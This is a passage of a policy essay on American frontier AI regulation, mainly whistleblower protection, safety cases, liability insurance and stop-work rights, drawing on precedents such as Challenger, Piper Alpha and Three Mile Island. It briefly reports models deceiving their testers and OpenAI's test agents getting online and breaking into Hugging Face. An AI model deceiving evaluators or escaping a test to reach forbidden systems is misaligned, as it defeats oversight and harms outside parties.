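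The law of 2025 was no stronger than the bill of 2024, even though evidence of risk had grown, which suggests that lawmakers had not simply been waiting for evidence. By 2025, OpenAI had said that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and researchers had caught several models deceiving their testers. But more developers had also published safety frameworks, so a law requiring them imposed little on those developers. This helps explain Anthropic's support and fits CSIS's conclusion that the state bills that succeeded matched what companies already did.

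Two of Newsom's main objections to SB 1047 apply equally to SB 53, the law he later signed. He faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 has the same computation threshold and adds a revenue threshold for its main duties. His own experts had advised against thresholds based on a developer's size. He also objected that SB 1047 did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, but SB 53 does not consider this either. The bills differed most in how much they required of developers, so that probably mattered most to him.

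Lobbying and the caution of two governors explain the missing duties better than the choice of precedent does. Newsom and Wiener could cite tobacco as a respectable reason to start with disclosure, but that precedent did not require them to stop there. Illinois added audits to the same kind of transparency law within a year of SB 53.

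## Protection for employees who report dangers

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. He had warned his managers six months earlier that a seal failure could cost lives. Thiokol at first advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. When NASA managers objected, four Thiokol executives conferred privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then approved the launch, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

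Boisjoly gave company documents to the Rogers commission and testified about the call. Thiokol then shut him out of redesigning the seals. He went on medical leave that summer with post-traumatic stress and never returned. In 1988 a federal court dismissed his lawsuits against the company. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the approval, and he too lost his responsibilities after testifying. Thiokol restored them after members of Congress protested.

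A law against retaliation might have saved Boisjoly's career, but it would not have made the executives listen to him. It might not have covered him if it protected only reports of illegal conduct, because no statute prohibited launching in the cold.

### What a protection law has to settle

Most of the value of these laws lies in how they answer seven questions:

1. Whom does the law cover? Contractors and former employees are often left out.
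2. What may they report? Some laws cover only breaches of law, while others include legal but dangerous conduct.
3. Who may receive the report? The usual answers are a manager, a regulator or Congress, and rarely the press.
4. What must the employee prove?
5. What does the employee get after winning?
6. How long does the employee have to complain?
7. Can an employment contract take these rights away?

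The burden of proof matters because employers seldom write down that they fired somebody for speaking up. Under the American nuclear, aviation and accounting laws, the employee has to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that an employee suing under the accounting law need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

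| Law, with later amendments | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Time to complain | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear provision, 1978 | Workers at plants, their contractors and the federal nuclear agencies | Breaches of nuclear law; specific safety concerns, as courts read it | Employer, government | 180 days | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
| Aviation law, 2000 | Workers at airlines, their contractors and aircraft manufacturers | Breaches of air safety rules | Employer, federal government | 90 days | Same |
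| Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002 | Workers at listed companies and their contractors | Fraud, breaches of securities rules | Manager, federal agency, Congress | 180 days | Same |
| Dodd-Frank, 2010 | People who report to the SEC | Breaches of securities law | SEC | Usually six years | Reinstatement, double back pay; separate cash rewards |

Congress passed the nuclear provision less than five months before Three Mile Island. It originally gave workers only 30 days to file a complaint, and appeals courts disagreed about whether it protected workers who had raised concerns only with a manager. Congress fixed both problems in 1992. The NRC can also fine a plant operator for retaliation, and its rules forbid agreements that discourage workers from raising safety concerns.

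The aviation whistleblower law originally covered airlines and their contractors, which left Boeing's engineers without clear protection while they worked on the 737 MAX. Congress extended the law to manufacturers in December 2020, after both crashes.

The Enron case shows how little protection some employees had before Sarbanes-Oxley. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president, warned Enron's chairman that the company might collapse in accounting scandals. Two days after she met him, an outside lawyer advised Enron that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Sarbanes-Oxley gave employees like her a federal claim for retaliation the following year.

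Dodd-Frank, the financial reform that followed the 2008 crisis, added financial rewards for whistleblowers. If an insider's information leads to more than $1 million in penalties, the SEC pays that person 10 to 30% of what it collects. The law also lets whistleblowers sue directly in federal court. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that only people who have reported to the SEC have this right, so an employee who has told only a manager has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley. SEC rules separately forbid confidentiality agreements that stop employees from contacting the agency.

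### How well the precedents worked

Employees who brought retaliation claims under Sarbanes-Oxley mostly lost. The law professor Richard Moberly (2007) examined all of the more than 700 decisions the Labor Department issued under the law in its first three years. Investigators ruled for the employee in 3.6% of the cases they decided, and employees won 6.5% of their appeals. These figures leave out settlements, in which employees may have received something. But Moberly found that officials read the law narrowly, often rejecting people because they had complained too late or worked for a part of the company that officials thought the law didn't cover. In 2010 Congress doubled the 90-day deadline and made clear that the law covered subsidiaries.

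Employees also can't predict from their legal rights how an employer will behave. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities.

The same study offers some of the best evidence that rewards encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where the False Claims Act lets insiders keep a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

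Tips to the SEC rose from about 3,000 in 2012 to more than 18,000 in 2023, and the agency had paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion by 2024. A rise in tips doesn't show that fraud fell, but Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) estimated that Dodd-Frank cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22% at companies newly exposed to rewards, compared with companies whose employees could already claim them under state laws.

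In a survey experiment, the law professors Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) found that people who already considered misconduct morally outrageous needed little payment to report it, and that offering them money could be counterproductive. Many AI safety researchers probably feel the same way about misconduct, so the case for paying them rests more on what they could lose by reporting than on any need to motivate them.

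### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

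That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms over such concerns, to let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a qualified independent organization, and to let them go public if those channels failed. They accepted that companies could still protect their trade secrets.

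A month later, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also made employees give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards. They had grounds to complain because Dodd-Frank had led to a rule against such terms. No equivalent rule covers an employee who wants to warn an AI regulator about a dangerous model.

### Dangerous conduct that breaks no law

Nuclear plants and airlines operate under thousands of pages of safety rules. A worker who sees something dangerous can usually point to a rule it breaks, so a law protecting reports of violations covers most dangers workers would report. Frontier AI has few binding safety rules, so training a model with weak safeguards, or testing its hacking skills in an environment with known security flaws, may be reckless without being illegal.

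Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* investigation reprinted in The Straits Times, reports that executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. Sayidali and colleagues consider a hypothetical employee who foresaw the break-in and reported the concern to the government, and conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person. Most state laws cover only reports of violations, although New York's also covers some dangers to the public.

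Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Congress has used the same phrase for decades to protect federal employees. The bill would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology.

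In cases about federal employees, courts applying the standard have considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. A report of a hole in a particular test environment should qualify. A warning that the race to build smarter models could end in disaster might be too general, though some insiders want to give that warning most. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. He was due to testify to the New York City Council the next month, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

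### The AI laws and drafts compared

| Text | Who is covered | What they may report | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the act | Court orders, legal costs |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees | Breaches of federal law on AI; unaddressed dangers; security weaknesses | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
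| Great American AI Act draft | Employees and contractors across the industry | Breaches of federal AI law | Same, with interest and legal costs |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Nobody | No protected reports | None |

SB 53 covers reports about some conduct that breaks no law, but only if the danger could cause mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. An employee who feared what happened in July, the theft of some code and data from another company, would have struggled to meet that test. The act also covers few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed who qualified. An engineer who ran the test servers, and might be the first to see a model misbehave, could fall outside the definition. SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports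 through it.

The draft Great American AI Act would cover far more people. Its whistleblower section applies to developers of every size, bars employers from using contracts or mandatory arbitration to escape it, and would stay in force after the audit rules expired. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the section as protecting reports of violations of federal AI law, and does not mention dangers that violate no such law. The draft would require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so employees could report a failure to do so as a violation. If a developer committed to less in its framework, its employees would have fewer violations to report.

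The sponsors left protection for employees who report dangers out of the FRONTIER Act. The July bill would create a confidential channel for members of the public to report incidents to the Commerce Department. An employee could use it, but the bill would not stop the company from firing that employee afterward.

Grassley's bill went to the Senate's health and labor committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Christopher Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment extended the protections to contractors.

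Protecting contractors matters more as outside evaluators begin working inside AI companies. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn that Grassley's original bill could leave out both evaluators hired to test frontier models and employees who report breaches of state AI laws. The second omission is odd because the main AI safety laws now in force in the United States are state laws.

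### The researchers OpenAI fired

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Twenty House Democrats protested in a letter to Sam Altman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Redwood was one of two groups OpenAI had invited to study the July attack. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the two employees who warned executives about monitoring.

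OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired agree that the researchers talked to outsiders but disagree about almost everything else. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak said the company fired him over how he communicated with METR, though he was OpenAI's technical contact for the METR investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for AI whistleblowers, quotes him as saying OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes.

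OpenAI has not published evidence that would settle the matter. Even if the researchers' account is right, they probably had no whistleblower claim. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a public post by Charlie Bullock, who wrote that the law protects California whistleblowers who disclose information within their company or to the government, but not to private groups or the press. Bullock knew of no law that protected sharing with an outside safety organization, and thought that probably none should. Grassley's bill would not change this, since it protects reports to managers, regulators and Congress.

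Bullock's position makes sense for an employee who picks an outside group to confide in, but less so when the company has invited the group in to investigate. An employee questioned by METR risks being fired for saying too much and may spoil the investigation by saying too little. A law for licensing auditors could let employees lawfully report to them, with the auditors bound by the same duty of confidentiality they owe the company. The July text of FRONTIER gives licensed auditors a right to interview staff but does not protect the staff who talk to them.

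The burden of proof matters in disputes like the one at OpenAI. In January, the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Under the contributing-factor test, she could use the timing as evidence that her objection contributed to her firing, and OpenAI would then have to prove its explanation to a high standard. An employer with a real reason should usually be able to meet that standard.

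### Trade secrets and security

AI companies have serious reasons to control what employees say. Nolan cites a *Bloomberg* report that some of the information behind the October firings concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A description of that architecture would help anyone trying to steal a model's weights. An employee may also misjudge a risk or reveal an attack method while trying to warn people about it.

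The drafts protect company secrets mainly by limiting who may receive a report. A regulator can read a company's confidential records without passing them to rivals, so protecting disclosures to the government puts those secrets at much less risk than protecting leaks to the press. A 2016 federal law already shields people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do it to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Like the older whistleblower laws, it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, so an AI statute would need to extend the protection to them.

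Confidential channels can also help security. If an engineer thinks a rival or a foreign government could easily steal a model, the company and the public both benefit from the engineer saying so early. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. An internal channel is often the fastest way to fix a problem, but the executives who decide what happens to a report may be the ones whose schedule it could delay.

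### Rewards, and somebody able to act

The main AI texts copy the aviation law's remedies more closely than Dodd-Frank's rewards. The rewards would be difficult to copy because they come out of penalties, and a company pays no penalty for a danger that breaks no law. Even when a company does break the law, the fine may be too small to fund an adequate reward. A single fine at SB 53's $1 million maximum would not pass Dodd-Frank's threshold for a reward. Even if it did, a 30% share would give the whistleblower $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million Kokotajlo had at stake. The daily fines in the Great American AI Act draft could support much larger payments. A reward fund that did not depend on fines could also cover dangers that break no law, but somebody would have to decide which warnings deserved money before anyone knew whether they were right.

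In the nuclear precedent, the regulator also had the power to act on a report. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant to shut down about a week after a tip that operators were sleeping on duty. But a regulator can have the power to act and still fail to stop the harm. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, began warning the SEC about Bernard Madoff in 2000, and the agency failed to stop the fraud before Madoff confessed in 2008.

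Congress has tended to put protection for AI employees who report dangers in one bill and the power to act on their reports in another. Grassley's bill would protect an employee who reported a dangerous model, but no official would gain a new power to stop it. The July text of FRONTIER would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the model but would not protect the employee. SAFE AI's resident evaluators would at least give employees an official to approach inside the building, and MONITOR's regulator could delay a release after a tip. Neither arrangement would help much if employees feared losing their jobs for reporting a danger.

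California comes closer to having both, because its Attorney General can receive reports under SB 53 and investigate them. He subpoenaed OpenAI around the time of the firings, as part of an inquiry into AI and cybersecurity. He can fine a developer for breaking the act, but the act gives him no power to block a model that is dangerous and legal.

Advocates for stricter laws have not always made this protection a priority. In their September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for the Senate to act. But they left whistleblower protection out of their minimum demands and listed it among other measures that deserved attention. Kokotajlo also signed the letter.

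## Lessons the proposals leave out and precedents they misread

A whistleblower can tell a regulator what a company has missed or hidden. After the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain required oil companies themselves to explain to the regulator, in writing and in advance, why their platforms were safe enough to run. American AI proposals have borrowed little from that requirement. They have also paid less attention to the nuclear industry's compulsory insurance and to offshore workers' right to stop a dangerous job.

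### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. The resulting leak exploded. The platform used paper permits to inform each shift which equipment was out of service. That system had already failed in 1987, when a worker died and a court fined the operator, Occidental.

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who ran the public inquiry, reported in November 1990. Energy Secretary John Wakeham told Parliament that his department's inspectors had visited regularly and found faults (Hansard, 1990). But Cullen thought the system paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety. Inspectors could find a broken pump without learning whether the night shift knew about it.

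Cullen's main remedy was the safety case, which works like this:

1. The operator identifies the major accidents that could happen on a particular installation.
2. It shows how it controls those hazards, how the crew would shelter and escape, and how its managers check that people follow the procedures.
3. It argues that it has reduced the risk to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable.
4. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, assesses the case and decides whether to accept it.
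5. The operator audits its own safety management, and the regulator checks those audits.

From the end of November 1995, every offshore installation needed an accepted safety case to operate legally in British waters. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the cost to industry at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. It also found evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, but this came from risk figures in a limited number of the safety cases and so depended on the industry's own calculations. Managers were mostly positive, though many complained about paperwork, and one company had to write separate cases for identical installations.

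The safety framework that California requires from AI developers describes how a company intends to test and protect its models in general. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements. A safety case would instead have to argue that one particular model is safe for a specific use, and someone outside the company could reject the argument.

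In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a rule like Britain's would have required OpenAI to persuade a regulator, before release, that the model did not need the extra safeguards. OpenAI would probably have failed, because it admitted that it had no definitive test of the model's autonomy.

OpenAI has since adopted safety cases voluntarily. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company said its safety rules were outdated and began rewriting them. In November it announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and that a model would need one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release. The review before staff use improves on a check at the point of sale.

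No American regulator can refuse one of OpenAI's safety cases. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. Occidental, which operated the Piper Alpha oil platform, also had senior managers overseeing safety, and Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1988 disaster there found them "too easily satisfied."

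Outside reviewers can also accept a weak safety case too easily. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14. The manufacturer had written a safety case for the Nimrod, and the defense ministry had signed it off. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the crash, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI regulator would need staff who could recognize a bad argument about a new model. In 1990 Frank Dobson, Labour's energy spokesman, told Parliament that Britain had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 offshore installations at the time of the Piper Alpha disaster. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, replied that he had raised inspectors' pay by 23% to compete with industry.

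### Liability and compulsory insurance

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957, a few months before the first full-scale American nuclear power plant began operating. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, and manufacturers were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The act required operators to buy the available insurance, added up to $500 million of government coverage, and capped everyone's liability at the total. A government study that year had estimated that a severe accident could cause $7 billion of property damage, so the cap was about 8% of the worst-case estimate.

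Later amendments replaced most of the government's share with the reactor operators' shared pool. That pool and the plant's own insurance now provide roughly $16 billion. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation for Fukushima would total 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion.

Price-Anderson also makes it simpler to decide whom to sue. The operator's insurance covers damage caused by its suppliers too, and after the most serious accidents the operator gives up most of its legal defenses. In return, the act caps the industry's liability. It is an awkward model for independent oversight because Congress designed it partly to get plants built.

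Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If that means liability without proof of carelessness, Hugging Face could recover its losses from OpenAI without showing that OpenAI had run its test carelessly. In an ordinary negligence suit, the two companies could spend years arguing over what a careful developer would have done in July 2026, when few settled standards existed. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warns that courts may be slow to respond to such problems because they can rule only on the cases before them.

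Other texts take different routes:

- The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal right to sue developers, and the companies that deploy their systems, over harm to businesses and consumers.
- The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill that makes frontier developers strictly liable. It would void contracts that shift the bill to somebody else.
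- The Great American AI Act draft would leave existing state remedies in place, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

Under any liability rule, a developer and its insurers can pay only as much as they have. A possible trillion-dollar loss therefore gives the developer no more financial reason to be careful than a loss just large enough to bankrupt it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and the usual answer is to make it buy insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake checks on it.

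Insurance also reduces what a company loses by being careless. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' checks outweigh that effect. He expects those checks to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers already punish companies for bad products. He wants a narrow requirement for frontier developers to insure against catastrophe, ideally through a specialized insurer that they own jointly. A developer could not meet this requirement with a "pure captive," an insurance company it sets up to cover only itself.

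Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research, and he acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business or encouraged clients to tick boxes. An AI insurer would also have to set premiums without a record of catastrophic losses. The nuclear insurers started with the same problem, but Congress capped their losses. If Congress copied that cap for AI without the compulsory insurance and the shared pool, it would mainly subsidize developers.

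### Workers who can stop the job

After the first explosion on Piper Alpha, neighboring platforms kept pumping oil into pipelines connected to it. Cullen concluded that their managers should have shut down sooner.

Offshore workers have since gained more say in such decisions. In Britain, they elect safety representatives, who can raise concerns and call in inspectors. In Norway, elected representatives can also halt work that puts lives in immediate danger until the labor inspectorate decides whether it can resume. Since 2013, a US rule adopted after Deepwater Horizon has required offshore operators to give everyone on an installation the authority to stop imminently dangerous work without fear of reprisal.

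SB 53 and Grassley's whistleblower bill protect some employees who report a danger, but neither lets them stop the work that causes it. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff responded to an alert by advising that the company's hacking test did not need to stop. The agents in the test got online 11 days later. Under a right like Norway's, which lets elected safety representatives stop dangerous work, a representative who disagreed with the on-call staff could have stopped the test while someone more senior looked at the alert.

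An employee who stops work might have misjudged the danger, and idle chips are expensive during a large training run. A quick review would limit the cost of a mistake, and pausing one test is cheaper than shutting down an oil platform. The bigger limitation is that stop-work rights cover only immediate physical danger. AI developers would need a definition of danger that included, for example, an agent gaining forbidden internet access. Even then, the right would not help a researcher who thought the company was building more powerful models too quickly.

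### How people misread the precedents

The NRC was already four years old when the accident at Three Mile Island made it famous, though it is easy to assume that the agency was created in response. It had also received a warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and survived. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent more than a year trying to get his superiors to take the problem seriously. He finally met two of the commissioners on March 22, 1979, six days before a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and the operators there made the same mistake.

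The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already existed when the Three Mile Island accident happened. That sequence suggests that AI needs a way to get an inspector's warning to somebody who will act on it, as well as a regulator like the NRC. Someone who thinks the accident led to the NRC's creation will conclude only that AI needs the regulator.

People also misread Piper Alpha as a case against dual mandates. The Department of Energy oversaw both oil production and safety, which Energy Voice says some people saw as a conflict of interest. Wakeham told Parliament that Cullen had found no evidence of the department putting production before safety, and that independence was not Cullen's reason for recommending that safety oversight move to another department. Wakeham was defending his own department, but Dobson, who was attacking it, quoted Cullen as finding the inspectors "inadequately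 trained, guided and led," a problem that moving them to another department would not have fixed.

Advocates tend to cite the reforms that followed a disaster and leave out the regulator that was already in place. In 1980, eight years before the Piper Alpha disaster, a government committee recommended putting offshore safety under a single agency, although most of its members wanted that agency to be the Department of Energy. Dobson said ministers had done virtually nothing about the committee's recommendations by the time of the disaster. The FAA, Amodei's model for AI oversight, let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash.

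The choice of industries also favors regulation. Aviation, drugs and nuclear power come up constantly in the AI debate, but the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 rarely does. It let about 62,000 chemicals stay on the market and required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. The agency worked for ten years on a ban on most uses of asbestos, but in 1991 a federal court threw out most of the ban because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. The agency did not ban the last type of asbestos used in the United States until 2024. The act is a much closer precedent than the FDA for Anthropic's October draft, which would also make the government prove its case in court.

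Aviation regulation may also get credit for safety gains that had other causes. Crashes drive away passengers, so airlines have a commercial reason to prevent them, and jet engines proved more reliable than the piston engines they replaced. Comparing aviation with AI cannot separate the effects of those causes from the effects of the FAA's rules.

### The review of the nuclear analogy

Researchers are more careful than politicians about such comparisons, but they also tend to find something to borrow. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 academic and policy works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She sorted them by the problem they address:

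- how governments first tried to control a new and transformative technology;
- rivalry and security between states;
- international institutions and treaties;
- domestic safety regulation.

Only the last group deals mainly with the kind of oversight the NRC provides. The others draw mostly on the bomb, the Cold War and arms control, so two people who compare AI to nuclear technology may be thinking of different institutions.

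Hatz calls the domestic group "quite optimistic." Its papers tend to recommend adapting the oversight models they study instead of rejecting them. One proposal would have private auditors review company governance and security, and public officials evaluate the most safety-critical models. Another would require developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance, which is close to Cullen's safety case.

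The optimism may partly reflect how Hatz chose her sample. She excluded works that made no recommendations for AI governance or reducing AI risk, so a paper that only found the nuclear comparison useless would not have qualified. The review is a good guide to how researchers use the analogy, but it cannot show how many experts think the analogy fails.

Hatz mainly concludes that a comparison can help even when the two technologies differ. It can supply concepts, show what is unlikely to work, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defense of studying nuclear history, but it helps less if a legislator wants to copy the NRC, since copying an institution requires the important conditions to match.

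### Arguments that AI is too different

**There is no settled science of AI failure.** Engineers can usually explain why a part broke in an air crash. Nobody can yet reliably explain why a model deceives its testers, so a regulator might have nothing solid to enforce. But American officials licensed reactors for well over a decade before the first full estimate of the odds of a major accident appeared in 1975. They relied on containment buildings, backup systems and distance from cities. Poor understanding of failures is a good argument against precise numerical limits, but whether it favors strict or weak oversight depends on who has to prove what. A developer that cannot explain its model would fail under Britain's offshore rule but could go ahead under Anthropic's draft.

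Models are easy to copy, and nobody can reliably recall published weights, which is a reason for stronger oversight, at least before release. Hatz notes that nuclear technology has no direct parallel to this. Some researchers want to control the advanced chips used for training, much as governments control uranium, though chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Chip controls also do little about a model already trained and released, so regulators would have to check security and dangerous abilities earlier than they do for most products.

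The offshore precedent supports the objection that AI changes faster than regulators can work. More than seven years passed between the explosion on Piper Alpha and the date when every installation needed an accepted safety case. Seven years before December 2026, OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2, which struggled to stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. Cullen's partial answer was to write rules that mostly set goals, so that operators could adopt better methods without waiting for new regulations. That approach, along with early emergency powers, would suit AI, but it gives officials more discretion and therefore more room for favoritism. The pace of AI development is a reason to avoid detailed statutes and long delays before they take effect, but it is a poor reason to have no regulator, since an agency can usually change a rule faster than Congress can.

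Foreign competition is the strongest argument for doing less. If American rules delayed a model by a year and a less careful foreign developer got there first, the world could face the same danger with less protection. The strength of this argument depends on the length of the delay, and a few weeks of testing would rarely decide the race. Preventing a model from escaping or being stolen also helps the country that built it. Hatz also describes a theoretical model of technology races in which close competition is especially dangerous and spending on safety can backfire by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. This is a reason to seek an agreement between rivals as well as domestic rules. The United States cooperated on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia and China. But cooperation on the more complex technologies required a lot of trust, because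 each side risked revealing secrets.

**There may be no chance to learn from an AI catastrophe.** Every reform that followed the disasters in this debate was possible because society survived and could learn from the accident. If an AI system caused a catastrophe that people could not recover from, no inquiry or reform could follow. This is a reason to have the strongest oversight, and to put it in place before the danger is certain. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied the Manhattan Project and rejected the idea of delaying AI safety work until just before the most powerful systems arrive. Soviet spies learned the project's secrets despite its security, and Ord expects that rivals would similarly stay close behind a leading AI developer, leaving it little time for safety work.

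Skeptics can reply that the same reasoning would justify banning almost anything that could conceivably lead to disaster. Evidence from tests and near misses has to show that such a disaster is plausible, and people still disagree about how likely it is. Those who find it plausible should rely less on liability than on approval before release, since after such a disaster there might be no working court to award damages.

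## How often safety regulators were created before a disaster

Legislatures have sometimes regulated a technology before it caused a disaster, though usually after smaller accidents and often because the people who would be regulated wanted rules.

### Why reform tends to wait

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington in the late 1970s to find out why Congress takes up some subjects and ignores others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three mostly separate streams of activity: officials notice problems; specialists work on proposals, often for years and with no crisis in mind; and elections and changes in public mood alter what politicians will risk. A policy window opens when somebody gets a chance to join the three, and it may close within months. Kingdon thought a disaster seldom opened a window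 by itself. He thought it was more likely to do so when it confirmed a worry people already had or was one of several similar accidents.

Political responses also vary by type of disaster. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares American responses to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in Alaska ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. One dispute had been whether federal law should override stricter state laws, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 left those laws in place. Three Mile Island had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to harm people could not see and an already polarized debate. However, the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident, so counting only statutes would understate the accident's effect. Birkland also found that a community of scientists and engineers had proposals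 ready when earthquakes struck. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and hearings after them dealt mostly with relief.

*Policy Shock* (2017), a book from a Duke University project, extends the comparison to Europe, Japan and financial crises. In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, Balleisen (2014), one of the book's editors, argued that reform is more likely to be significant than cosmetic if a government already wanted a reform that somebody had blocked, if the harm has clear victims and villains, and if people think the accident could happen to them. Even then, the process often takes a decade or more. Balleisen tentatively classed Deepwater Horizon as a case of limited or cosmetic change.

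Germany's response to Fukushima fits the pattern of disasters reviving blocked reforms. A 2002 law had scheduled the closure of German reactors, but a later government postponed the closures in 2010. Within months of the accident, parliament restored an early closure date. France, which had no such law, kept its reactors running.

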